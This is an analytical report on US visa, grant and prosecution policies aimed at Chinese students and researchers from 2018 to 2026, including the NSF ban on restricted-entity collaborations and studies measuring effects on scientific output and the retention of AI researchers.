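The estimate is equal to between 16 and 27 per cent of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who began American graduate programmes in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) each year. US officials preferred to compare such numbers with all 370,000 or so Chinese students in the country, which makes the share about 1 per cent, but most of those students were undergraduates, were outside science or had already arrived.

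The official counts are lower. The State Department revoked more than 1,000 visas in the first four months. In fiscal 2021, it refused 1,964 visas under the proclamation and issued 90,301 F-1 visas, the main student visa, to Chinese students, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. The fiscal 2022 figures no longer list the proclamation separately. They show 1,764 temporary visa refusals under all such presidential orders combined.

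The estimate could be right despite the gap, because it included people the order would deter from applying as well as those a consulate would refuse. The researchers thought the deterred group might be larger. The pandemic also disrupted applications in both years. Refusals are therefore a minimum for the order's effect, and nobody can count the students who read about it and applied to universities in Singapore or London instead.

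### Why Biden kept it

The Biden administration defended the proclamation as narrow. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, a university association, told The PIE News that the State Department believed it had used the proclamation to refuse less than 2 per cent of applications. She said officials were trying to take "very targeted action on a national security concern". Some Democrats had already supported the idea. Before she became Biden's deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks had written with Anja Manuel that a narrow version made "perfect sense", but that a broad one would send talent to China.

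Universities had a different impression. AAU, which represents leading research universities, joined 40 other associations in asking for a briefing after reports that consulates were applying the order "very broadly". Both descriptions may be accurate, because a rule that excludes almost everyone from a few universities will still exclude only a small share of all Chinese applicants. The 1,964 refusals in 2021 equal about 2 per cent of the F-1 visas issued to Chinese students that year, but about a tenth of the usual yearly intake into STEM graduate programmes.

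### Is a university a good test of risk?

Institution-based screening has advantages. A visa officer with a few minutes for an interview cannot predict what an applicant will do in five years, but can check where the applicant studied. Many graduates of the Seven Sons go on to work for the army or state arms companies. Keeping the list secret is hard on applicants, but it makes it more difficult for Beijing to send people by another route.

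The test still catches many people who pose little risk. The Seven Sons are prestigious universities, and a teenager may choose one for the same reasons as any other good engineering school. About three-quarters of the students affected by the order are probably heading for master's degrees, which usually involve more coursework than research. Sichuan University had more than 15,000 graduates in 2019, so a link to the university reveals little about which laboratory, if any, a person worked in. The FBI's own analysts doubted what a direct army link proved, and a bachelor's degree from a civilian university is weaker evidence.

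In August 2021, according to The World, the Chinese government complained that border officers in Houston had turned back three students with valid visas after finding photographs of military training on their phones. Chinese universities require most new students to take a short course of such training.

The test also misses people from departments at other Chinese universities that are known to do military work, according to Zwetsloot and colleagues. Undergraduates are exempt, as are researchers on H-1B visas for skilled workers, who made up about 18 per cent of international scholars at American universities. A Chinese intelligence service could also pick a graduate with no suspect employer or degree to place in a laboratory. China specialists and university officials think visiting researchers are riskier on average than students, yet no public data show where the roughly 48,000 Chinese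 scholars at American universities in 2018–19 had worked before.

The State Department's 2 per cent figure therefore shows that the order has a small reach, but not that it is precise. To show precision, the department would have to publish how often the people it refused had worked on military projects, and how often the people it admitted later caused harm. Without that evidence, attendance at a listed university is a good reason to examine an application more closely, but a poor reason to refuse it automatically. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, suggested in 2020 that the order might be redundant, given export controls and Visas Mantis. That slightly overstates the case, because both depend on spotting a problem with a particular person or technology, but they do let the government examine the work itself.

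### What is known about AI students

Visa rules have treated artificial intelligence as a sensitive field since at least 2002, when the alert list included it under robotics. AI students are unlikely to benefit from the proclamation's exemption for harmless fields. Chinese plans for military-civil fusion list such broad technologies, including "intelligent unmanned vehicles", that Zwetsloot and colleagues expected the proclamation to cover all of STEM.

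The PIE News reported that a student in the fifth year of a doctorate on AI in transportation visited her family in China and was refused a visa to return to the United States under the proclamation. She had been in the United States since 2018 and had to continue her course remotely. She had already had years of access to an American laboratory, so the refusal could do little about what she had learned.

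There seems to be no reliable count of leading AI researchers who trained at the 11 universities. The nearest figure covers all sciences. Of the 4,797 graduates of Chinese universities who earned American STEM doctorates in 2017 and answered a government survey, 517, or about 11 per cent, had first degrees from the 11. The share could be higher in AI, because several of the 11 are strong in computing and electronics. It could be lower among the most prominent AI researchers, because many of them studied at Tsinghua or Peking University, which the order probably does not cover. Some commentators have urged the State Department to add those two, which would have a much larger effect on American AI laboratories.

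### Revocations and welcomes in 2025

On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in "critical fields". This group was much larger than students with a degree from one of 11 universities. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, said that if the government counted all 18 technologies on its critical list, the policy would cover nearly every STEM student and could reach more than 100,000 students from China and Hong Kong.

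Two weeks later, after trade talks with China, President Trump took a friendlier tone and said he had always been fine with Chinese students attending American universities. In August he spoke of admitting 600,000, more than twice the 277,000 then enrolled. The White House said he meant two years' worth of visas and was not changing policy.

It is hard to tell how far officials carried out Rubio's threat. Mondaq's *The Current Immigration Reality For Academic Institutions* reports that the State Department had revoked 8,000 student visas between Trump's return and early 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* puts revocations of all kinds of visas at more than 100,000 by July. Neither figure shows how many of the visas belonged to Chinese students. Revocation can block re-entry, and a person whose visa is revoked while in the country may also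 face deportation.

### Fees and time limits

The newest restrictions apply to every nationality. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which many universities use to hire foreign staff and many foreign graduates need for a first permanent job. He followed it a year later with *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2026). Applicants for some visas must also make their social media profiles public.

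The Department of Homeland Security then stopped letting students stay for as long as they were enrolled. Its July 2026 final rule, effective 15 September, admits F and J visa holders for no more than four years, according to National Law Review's *DHS Publishes Final Rule Replacing Duration of Status With Fixed Admission Periods* (2026). Anyone who needs longer must apply for an extension and provide biometric data, or leave and seek readmission. Since American doctorates commonly take five or six years, most doctoral students will need at least one extension. Students already in the country can generally stay until their programme's end date, up to four years from September 2026.

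The rule also stops graduate students from changing programme or university except in rare circumstances, such as a school closing, according to Garfinkel Immigration Law Firm's *DHS Eliminates ‘duration Of Status’ For F, J And I Nonimmigrants* (2026). A doctoral student whose supervisor moves to another university may be unable to follow. Homeland Security argued that it could not properly monitor more than 1.8 million student admissions a year, and cited people who had stayed on student visas for decades. David Bier of the Cato Institute replied that the limits on study and transfers had no legal basis, according to Reuters' *US to tighten visa regulations for foreign students, journalists* (2026). The first Trump administration proposed a similar rule in 2020, which Biden withdrew.

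### The fall in Chinese enrolment

Chinese enrolment in the US was already falling before Trump returned to office. The South China Morning Post's *China calls on US to end ‘toxic’ Trump-era visa rules for students* puts it at about 370,000 in the 2019–20 academic year, and the US-China Education Trust gives 277,000 for 2024. The pandemic caused part of the drop, and the visa order caused another part by refusing or deterring a few thousand applicants a year.

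The latest fall in student visas has been faster. Between May and August 2025, the months when most students get their visas, the United States issued about 40,000 F-1 visas to Chinese students, 34 per cent fewer than a year earlier. The figures come from the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favours lower immigration, and appear in Sing Tao Headline's *美拒發簽證10年新高華留學生大減34% 官媒抨國安為名搞限制* (2026). George Fishman, a legal fellow there, welcomed the decline as good for American workers and national security.

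Visas for Indian students fell by 62 per cent over the same months, although no proclamation about military-civil fusion applies to India. General immigration policy is therefore a likelier cause of most of the Chinese decline than fear of espionage. The drop of about 21,000 Chinese visas in one summer is also at least four times the number of students Proclamation 10043 was expected to block in a year.

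## What replaced the China Initiative after 2022?

After Olsen ended the China Initiative in February 2022, research grants became the government's main way to influence scientists' ties with China. Grant conditions apply to everyone in an American laboratory, including citizens, while visa rules apply only to foreigners. A funding agency can also withhold money without proving a crime. Universities that depend on that money will often act before the agency does, as they did during the NIH inquiries.

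### What researchers must disclose

The system that replaced the China Initiative is based on the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum* (2021), usually called NSPM-33. President Trump signed it on 14 January 2021, in his last week in office, while the initiative was still running, and the Biden administration kept it. It directs every agency that funds research to ask project leaders about their jobs, their other research support, their positions at home and abroad, and any part in a foreign talent programme, including a pending application. These disclosures include unpaid honorary titles and non-cash support, such as laboratory space or a visiting student paid by someone else.

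Researchers must update these answers at least once a year. If they break the rules, an agency can end the grant, stop them from working on it or bar them from federal funding. Prosecutors can still charge those who intentionally give false information. The memorandum also asks agencies to use standard forms and to let people correct mistakes. These rules address a weakness in the cases against the professors, since Chen's prosecution collapsed over what the form had required. Today's form asks about foreign posts, so a scientist who omits one in Wuhan would struggle to argue that the form didn't require it.

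The memorandum has weaker safeguards against unproven suspicions. In it, the White House told agencies to consider warning other funders even when "a final determination has not yet been made". Agencies must respect due process and privacy, but a scientist could still lose a second grant before anyone has decided whether there was a problem with the first. The White House also told the FBI's field offices to build closer relationships with universities.

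Institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding must certify that they run a research security programme. It should cover cybersecurity, foreign travel and insider threats, with export-control training where needed. The White House issued guidance for agencies in January 2022, according to COGR, an association of research institutions, and AAU's *Valuing Both Open Scientific Inquiry and National Security* called it encouraging. According to West Virginia University's *NSPM-33 Data & Technology Impacts*, agencies' policies on these programmes would start to take effect in July 2025, and universities would then have up to 18 months to comply. Some may therefore have until January 2027, six years after Trump signed the memorandum.

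### The ban on "malign" talent programmes

With the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, Congress went beyond requiring disclosure. The act bars staff of federal research agencies from all foreign talent programmes, but grant holders only from "malign" ones, according to Counsel Stack's *Requirements for foreign talent recruitment programs*.

The definition, which Northwestern University's *Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program* summarises for its staff, has two parts. A country of concern must sponsor the programme, and the act names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The programme must also have at least one suspect feature, such as a contract that the researcher cannot end, or a requirement to hand over unpublished information without permission, hide membership, recruit other researchers, or repeat work that an American grant already pays for.

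This is a better test than membership alone, because most of the features describe harm to an employer or funder. The act also lets researchers publish, attend international conferences and advise foreign students, unless a listed institution or programme pays for or organises the activity. A professor may still find it difficult to apply the test to a vaguely worded contract from a Chinese university.

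When they apply for a grant, and every year while it lasts, senior researchers must certify that they do not belong to a malign foreign talent recruitment programme. Their university must certify that it has told them about the rule and that they have complied, according to PolicyRisk's *Malign foreign talent recruitment program prohibition*.

### How an agency reviews a proposal

Scientific reviewers first judge whether a proposal deserves funding, and security staff then look at the people and the subject. The NSF, the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, set out its method in 2024 and tried it first on quantum research. Staff check whether senior members of the team hold posts at or take money from institutions on a US restricted list. They look for past failures to disclose, then consider whether the work could foreseeably be used in ways that affect national security.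 If they find a problem, they can ask the university to fix it, for example by having the researcher give up a Chinese appointment.

The Pentagon's 2023 policy uses a table that matches each kind of foreign tie, such as a talent contract, Chinese funding or a patent first filed in China, with a response ranging from no action to rejection. Unlike Proclamation 10043, the table generally gives old ties less weight than recent ones. Reviewers assess one team and one project, which makes this kind of review more precise than a visa rule based on someone's university. But it depends heavily on honest disclosure, so it is more likely to catch careless researchers than competent spies.

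The two governments similarly narrowed their own cooperation. Their science and technology agreement, first signed in 1979, lapsed in August 2024 after two short extensions. On 13 December 2024 they renewed it for five years, but only for basic research between government bodies. The new version excludes critical and emerging technologies such as artificial intelligence, and adds terms on researchers' safety and two-way data sharing. The agreement keeps official channels open in areas such as weather and health research, but it does not exempt a professor's own project with Nanjing University from the grant rules.

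### Congress tries to go further

Many Republicans wanted the China Initiative back. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package whose accompanying report included instructions for the Justice Department to restore the programme's policies. Samson (2026) reports in *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* that Tom Cole, an Oklahoma Republican, defended the language as necessary against Chinese technology theft. 82 groups supported a letter from the Congressional Asian Pacific American Caucus opposing the language, and lawmakers removed it in January 2026. A later attorney general could still restart the programme without an order from Congress, as Sessions did when he created it, so Samson's statement that the removal "blocks" the programme is too strong.

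The SAFE Research Act would have affected far more scientists. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, sponsored the bill. It would have denied federal science funding to researchers who, in the previous five years, had worked with institutions tied to China or another adversary, including on joint papers. The House included it in its version of the annual defence bill in September 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final law that December. The five-year rule was its least defensible part, because it would have penalised people for work that their own government had allowed and sometimes paid for.

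Other proposals of the time were narrower. The Protecting American Research and Talent Act, also from September 2025, would bar federal funding for fundamental research done with Chinese universities that support national defence. Mondaq also describes a failed amendment to the defence bill that would have required universities to track some Pentagon-funded researchers after they left and report any later work with foreign entities of concern.

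### The committee's evidence

Moolenaar's committee relied mostly on published papers. In September 2025 its investigators reported finding about 1,400 papers from the previous two years in which Pentagon-funded researchers had worked with Chinese partners. More than half involved institutions with ties to China's defence research and industry. The committee put the value of the grants behind the papers at more than $2.5 billion, but that total includes the full value of each grant, not just the money spent on joint work.

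One case is more troubling than the totals. In February 2026 Moolenaar and Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to NASA and the FBI about a Stanford professor. They cited allegations that the professor did NASA-funded research with a scientist from the University of Science and Technology of China, possibly in breach of the ban that prosecutors used against Hu. The professor also held a position at a high-pressure research centre belonging to the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons. Mondaq reports that about 58 of the professor's joint papers acknowledged US Energy Department support, including 31 with the Chinese centre. Both the centre and the academy are on the Entity List.

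Taxpayers can reasonably object to funding a scientist who also works for a rival's nuclear weapons establishment, even if every result is public. Critics mainly answer that a count of joint papers doesn't show what the Chinese side gained beyond the published article, or what the Americans learned in return. Peter Michelson, a physicist at Stanford, told the journal Science that the NSF's planned restrictions would harm American science and bring it no benefit, according to 陳, in *10月上路！美媒：NSF新規上路 美國幾乎全面禁止與中國科學家合作*. The claim that there would be no benefit is hard to believe where the partner is a weapons laboratory, but much more plausible for a joint paper on astronomy.

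The committee has changed universities' behaviour without passing a law. It examined nine institutes run jointly by American and Chinese universities, and eight had closed under its scrutiny by September 2025, according to 聯合新聞網's *美國家科學基金新規 可能大範圍衝擊中美學術合作*. One was the University of California, Berkeley's institute with Tsinghua University in Shenzhen. The committee was still investigating Duke University's campus in Kunshan.

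### From managing risk to banning partners

On 8 July 2026 the NSF announced that it would prohibit collaborations with restricted institutions. Its *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* explains that the NSF no longer considers safeguards sufficient to manage the risk of such projects. Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, describes the change as a move from case-by-case approval to a full ban.

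Under the plan, no NSF money may pay for research with an organisation on the government's restricted lists, or with its employees. Senior researchers may not hold a post at a listed organisation, or take research support from one, while their award lasts. They and their university must certify compliance when they submit a proposal. The NSF intended to apply the rule in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, together with its new instructions for grant holders. *New NSF Policy On Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*, a lawyers' article on Mondaq, described it as unclear whether the rule would cover existing awards.

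SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* (2026), relaying the report in Science, says the ban would stop work with "nearly all Chinese research institutions". That is probably an exaggeration. The lists include hundreds of Chinese organisations, among them Nanjing University and the Beijing Institute of Technology, but 聯合新聞網 notes that Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Zhejiang universities were not on them. The rule may change little for some of the listed universities, where scholars told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*New US policy seeks to restrict research collaboration with China*) that work with American institutions had already largely stopped.

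The effect of the NSF's policy depends largely on what it means by "collaboration". 陳 reports a dispute over whether the word covers co-authorship or a scientific conversation at a conference. If it covers both, a careful American scientist might avoid a colleague in Nanjing altogether. Denis Simon, a former senior administrator at Duke Kunshan University, feared that the policy would lead to abuse of the lists, but he did not expect objections to change the policy much.

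Moolenaar called the plan "commendable and commonsense" and urged other agencies to follow. His committee scheduled a hearing for 15 July, where officials from the NSF, NIH and the Energy Department's science office were due to testify. By then NIH had already closed 21 biomedical databases to scientists in China and five other countries. In May, the White House budget office had proposed a broader rule that would ban federally funded research with whole "countries of concern". The ban would cover Tsinghua, and 陳 notes that it would even stop American scientists from working with Omar Yaghi, a Nobel laureate whom Tsinghua has recruited. Congress has prevented the budget office from completing the rule before 11 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026).

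The Pentagon already operates under such a ban. It may not fund fundamental research that involves an institution on its Section 1286 list, named after part of a 2018 defence law. The list's July 2026 edition has 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon*. In August the Pentagon ordered audits of 30 universities, and in October it announced more than 80 terminations or related steps. Some were "precautionary" and concerned organisations not on the list. The Pentagon did not say how many, so outsiders cannot tell how far the universities went beyond the rule's requirements.

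### A "China Initiative 2.0"?

Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who defended Gang Chen, believes the China Initiative has returned without its name. He told an Asian American Scholar Forum panel in June 2026 that he had seen a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China (Seth, 2026, *'China Initiative 2.0'*). Some had faced searches at home or questioning at the border, but most had not been charged. Clay Zhu, a California lawyer on the same panel, said the authorities had turned from criminal prosecution to civil enforcement, which attracts less attention and works better (NextShark, *Trump's crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*).

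Civil cases are easier to win than criminal ones. Under the False Claims Act, the government can sue anyone who knowingly uses a false statement to obtain federal money, and can recover three times its loss plus penalties. It only has to show that its claim is more likely true than not, and recklessness about the truth counts as knowledge. The yearly certifications give it a clear statement to test. It must still show that the falsehood was material, which is the point on which Tao won his appeal, but it has begun preparing for that argument. An April 2025 executive order provides that compliance with the rules on reporting foreign gifts may be material to a university's eligibility for grants, according to Hunton's *Federal Certification and Contracting Requirements for Colleges and Universities*. Ohio State settled a civil case of this general kind, which gives other universities a strong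 reason to police their own staff.

Fisher and Zhu are well placed to notice a change, but lawyers hear mostly from people under investigation, and neither gave a count. Patel reported an increase in China-related arrests, which supports the claim only weakly. The claim is also harder to check than complaints about the original initiative, because an inquiry that ends with a resignation or a lost grant doesn't appear on any list of cases.

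Democrats on the House committee made a different complaint at a hearing that June. Greg Stanton of Arizona said the administration had dismantled federal offices that tracked foreign influence. If he is right, the administration has put more pressure on universities while weakening some of the government's means of finding foreign operations.

### The case of Youhuang Xiang

The best-documented recent case was criminal, though much of the punishment was not imposed by a court. Youhuang Xiang, a Chinese plant biologist and postdoctoral researcher at Indiana University, received a package in March 2024 from a science and technology trading company in Guangzhou. It was labelled as women's underwear but contained plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists use to move genes between cells. Border officers questioned him at Chicago's airport in November 2025. He first denied smuggling, then admitted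 that the label was deliberately false, according to *IU Biology Researcher Pleads Guilty to Smuggling E. coli DNA from China*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Indiana. The officers cancelled his visa at once, and the FBI arrested him.

Prosecutors charged Xiang with two counts of smuggling and one of making false statements. He pleaded guilty to one smuggling count and agreed to deportation. In April 2026 the judge sentenced him to time served, about four months, plus a $500 fine and a year's supervised release. He had faced up to 20 years in prison, according to WFIU/WTIU News' *IU researcher sentenced for smuggling* (2026). The court also heard that he had lied to immigration officers about belonging to the Communist Party.

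The evidence does not support officials' claims of a dangerous plot. Tom Wheeler, the US attorney, spoke of "grave national security threats", and Patel said publicly that Xiang had smuggled E. coli, a bacterium. But purified plasmid DNA is not alive and cannot infect anyone, according to Roger Innes, who ran the laboratory. Xiang's lawyer said prosecutors had accepted in court that the material was not dangerous. Even the head of the FBI's Indianapolis office told WFIU/WTIU News (*‘Hysteria’ or national security?*, 2026) that his agents had found no "nefarious purpose".

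Innes also offered an innocent reason for the false label. He said most Chinese universities block exports of biological material to American researchers, so scientists hire shippers who disguise the contents to evade Chinese controls. If so, Xiang was bringing material out of China for research funded by the US Agriculture Department, the opposite of transferring technology to China. The explanation fits the facts but doesn't excuse the lie, because customs officers can't inspect parcels properly if scientists mislabel them.

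Xiang lost his career in the United States, although a fine and a warning might have been enough in the spirit of Olsen's 2022 standard for academic cases. The case also disrupted his laboratory. FBI agents took notebooks, laptops and hard drives and had not returned them by April 2026. The Agriculture Department ended a research agreement with Innes without giving a reason. The university then told Innes he could not exchange biological materials with a researcher in China while the federal investigation continued.

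## What did the scrutiny cost American science, and what did it protect?

One laboratory lost a researcher, its notebooks and a federal research agreement because of the case against Youhuang Xiang. Researchers have studied the scrutiny's effect on science as a whole through surveys and publication records. American science relies heavily on people from China. In 2018, China-born researchers working in the United States contributed to 27 per cent of papers with an American address, according to *Creating and Connecting US and China Science*.

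### Who left

The most quoted figure is a 75 per cent rise after 2018 in the number of scientists of Chinese descent leaving the United States. It comes from *Caught in the Crossfire*, by Xie, Lin and colleagues, released as a preprint in 2022 and published in PNAS in 2023. They inferred departures from the addresses on scientific papers. They searched a database of more than 200 million publications for authors who had one of 832 common Chinese surnames and whose first paper came from an American institution. If an author stopped using American addresses and published from another country, they counted a departure and dated it to the first paper after the last one with an American address.

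The published version counted 19,955 departures between 2010 and 2021, with the annual number rising from 900 to 2,621. Stanford SCCEI's research brief *Reverse Brain Drain?* reports that the share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from about 48 per cent in 2010 to 67 per cent in 2021. The method misses women who changed their surname when they married. It also dates moves late, because a paper can take a year or more to appear, so some departures recorded in 2019 probably began before the China Initiative did.

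The 75 per cent figure covers all destinations. Even the study's supplement, quoted by Chemistry World, describes the faster departures only as "coinciding with the launch of the China Initiative". For moves to China alone, The Washington Times (2022) reported a 40 per cent increase since 2018. In the preprint's yearly counts, moves to China rose from 715 in 2015 to 1,062 in 2018 (49 per cent), and then to 1,490 in 2021. The number kept growing after the initiative began, but no faster in percentage terms than before. The pandemic may have held it down by making travel harder.

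Other data also show that returns to China were rising before the China Initiative began. A study reported by Physics World found that more than 4,500 Chinese researchers returned from the United States to China in 2017, about twice as many as in 2010. The study counted people who had first published in China, so its totals aren't comparable with those of Xie and colleagues.

China was meanwhile offering scientists larger budgets, prestige and capable colleagues. Some prominent returnees had also kept professional ties to China for years before moving back. CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* gives the example of Duan Luming, a quantum physicist who left the University of Michigan for Tsinghua University in 2018. He had joined a Chinese talent programme in 2001, helped to set up Tsinghua's quantum centre in 2010 and held a professorship there from 2011. His move may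 have had little to do with the Justice Department. Xie and colleagues had no comparison group, so their counts can't be used to work out how many of the others would have left anyway.

### How afraid were they?

Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese origin at American universities. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held a federal grant, 45 per cent had considered not applying for another.

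Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The 72 per cent combines 51 per cent who felt unsafe with 21 per cent who were unsure. The 45 per cent falls to 34 per cent when calculated across the whole sample.

The recruitment method matters more. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which formed in response to Gang Chen's arrest, ran the survey. It asked its 55 members and the presidents of 11 Chinese American professional associations to forward the link, so nobody knows how many people saw it and didn't reply. Academics who felt threatened had more reason to answer, and respondents knew what the survey was for. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that both problems would exaggerate the harm. The share of engineers and computer scientists in their sample was also about twice that in census data on roughly similar academics, and people in those fields were more fearful than most.

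A University of Arizona survey, conducted with the Committee of 100 in mid-2021, had a better design. It went to every scientist with a Chinese name at 83 universities and a random sample of other scientists. About 51 per cent of the Chinese scientists reported considerable fear of US government surveillance, against 12 per cent of the others. Only 6.8 per cent of those invited answered, so the exact shares are uncertain, but it is hard to explain so wide a gap by who chose to reply.

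In the survey by Xie and colleagues, 67 per cent gave government investigations as a reason for feeling unsafe, and 65 per cent cited anti-Asian hatred and violence. Among people who intended to avoid federal grants, though, 84 per cent feared legal liability for mistakes on forms. That fear was reasonable, because professors had been prosecuted over grant forms. *Pandora's Box* reports that Monica Bertagnolli, then director of NIH, later acknowledged the "unintended consequences of creating a difficult climate" for Asian researchers.

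Scientists who think about leaving also may not leave. Xie and colleagues describe the number who returned to China as very small relative to all Chinese American scientists. They also cite a 28 per cent fall in NSF grant applications from Asian Americans between 2011 and 2020, compared with 17 per cent overall, but most of that period came before the initiative.

### The cost of having Chinese partners

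To separate the effects of the scrutiny from those of other changes around 2018, economists and political scientists have compared scientists who were exposed to it with similar scientists who were less exposed. If both groups followed the same trend before 2018 and then diverged, the scrutiny is a likelier explanation. This method, called difference-in-differences, accounts for anything that affected both groups equally, but not for another shock that fell mainly on people with Chinese ties.

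*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examines the effects of the NIH inquiries by comparing two groups of life scientists in the United States. The first group was 35,140 scientists who had published with a partner at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014. The second was 78,086 who had published with foreign partners in that period but with none in China up to 2018. After 2018, the scientists with Chinese ties published about 2 per cent fewer biomedical papers than the comparison group's output would predict, and their papers received about 10 per cent fewer citations.

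The 2 per cent drop in output is small. Before the inquiries, these scientists averaged about six biomedical papers a year each, so the drop amounts to roughly one fewer paper each every eight years. The drop in citations is more serious if it reflects weaker work. But part of it could come from a smaller Chinese readership, since papers written with Chinese partners probably draw many of their citations from China.

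The two groups also differed at the start. Scientists with Chinese partners published twice as many papers as the others and received three times as many citations. Jia and colleagues got similar results after reweighting the groups to make them more alike, and saw no sign that the groups had been diverging before 2018.

The decline began in 2019, before the virus had spread, and was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money and on work with China. Both findings count against the most obvious rival explanation, the pandemic. The pandemic could still have made the later losses larger, because China did not officially reopen its borders until 2023, which must have hurt laboratories with Chinese partners more than those with European ones.

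Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists, who described lost NIH funding, fewer Chinese students and collaborators, and reluctance to start new projects with China. New projects take years to produce publications, so the study may reflect only the earliest losses.

The effect on grant money was larger. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, matched 6,926 American scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese partners between 2009 and 2013 with 13,685 whose foreign partners were all in other countries. After 2018, the scientists with Chinese ties received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year than their matches. Total funding fell by about 11 per cent, a borderline statistically significant result. The data cover grants awarded, not applications, so they can't show whether agencies turned these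 scientists down or the scientists stopped applying, though the surveys suggest that at least some stopped.

Scientists with Chinese ties were also more likely to stop publishing. By the end of 2021, 92 per cent of them were still active, compared with 95 per cent of the others, a difference of roughly 200 people. Scientists of Asian descent made up 56 per cent of the group with Chinese ties but 64 per cent of those who stopped.

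Many scientists with Chinese ties changed subject, as Gang Chen did when he moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Those who switched had no significant shortfall in federal funding compared with similar scientists without Chinese ties. But scientists who can change field may have had more options to begin with, so this doesn't show that switching reliably protects funding. Switching gave no significant protection to Asian or early-career scientists, and in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology and electronics it was associated with larger losses.

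### Students who went elsewhere

The NIH and NSF could lose future scientists as well as current ones. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) compared ethnically Chinese graduate students with others, using CVs that researchers post on ORCID, an online registry. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 15 per cent less likely to start a doctorate in the United States, and those who did became 4 per cent less likely to stay after graduating.

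Better universities in China can't fully explain this, because in both cases the students became more likely to go to another English-speaking country. The pandemic can't explain it either, because the figures stop in 2019. The pattern also held for ethnically Chinese students from outside China, who weren't subject to the 2018 visa limits. ORCID profiles are voluntary and names are an imperfect guide to ethnicity, but neither problem seems likely to produce such a sudden change.

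However, the change began around 2016, two years before the China Initiative. Flynn and colleagues attribute it to worsening relations and anti-Chinese sentiment during and after Donald Trump's first presidential campaign. If they are right, the initiative added to an existing problem, and ending it could not have undone all the damage. They also estimate that, after 2016, the output of ethnically Chinese scientists already working in America fell by 2 to 6 per cent relative to matched colleagues, and the rate at which they stopped publishing altogether rose by 7 per cent.

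### What China lost

Chinese scientists with American partners also did worse. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compared researchers in China who had often worked with Americans but never with Europeans to those with the opposite history. After 2018, citations to researchers with American ties fell by 6 per cent relative to the other group, and their papers in top journals fell by about 9 per cent. The declines were largest among the best researchers, especially in fields that Americans dominated. Researchers with American ties found other co-authors, but less accomplished ones.

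The comparison assumes that work with Europe shows what would have happened without the American measures. If European universities also became warier of China, the estimate is too low. The study also does not isolate the China Initiative, since it treats all the American restrictions of 2018 as one event. Aghion and colleagues note that a similar study by Li and Wang found a considerably smaller effect.

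Aghion and colleagues roughly estimate that researchers in China, who published about 60,000 papers in top journals in 2021, might have published 72,000 if they had not lost American collaborations. The estimate extrapolates from a selected group to the whole country, so it could easily be wrong. Even on that estimate, China's output of top papers continued its upward trend.

Reading American research mattered less to productivity than working with Americans. Flynn and colleagues found that after 2016 the share of references in Chinese papers that went to American work fell by 4 to 7 per cent relative to references to British work. American scientists cited Chinese papers as much as before. Yet Chinese researchers who had relied heavily on American publications did not become measurably less productive. A co-author's skill and judgement are harder to replace than a published paper, which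 remains available to anyone.

Some defenders of the scrutiny would count China's losses as a success. That view makes sense for military technology, but much less for most joint papers, which Americans helped write and could use. Jia and colleagues found that the fields most affected by the NIH inquiries grew more slowly in both countries, which also counts against this view.

### Do the best AI researchers stay?

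The United States has kept most of the leading Chinese AI researchers it had in 2019. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed up a 2020 study of 675 researchers who had written 175 papers, picked at random from those accepted at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of these researchers, 100 had studied for a first degree in China and were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. That is close to the past long-term stay rate of about 90 per cent among Chinese researchers who came to America for doctorates, so there is little sign of an exodus.

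With a sample of only 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79 to 92 per cent. The study also classed employers by where they were headquartered, so a researcher at an American company's laboratory in Beijing would still count as staying. A high average can also hide important losses. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who went to China, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models.

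AI researchers may have stayed for reasons that don't apply to biologists. Silicon Valley often pays two or three times as much as Chinese technology companies, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026). Researchers at companies like Google also don't need federal grants, and 41 of the 87 worked for companies.

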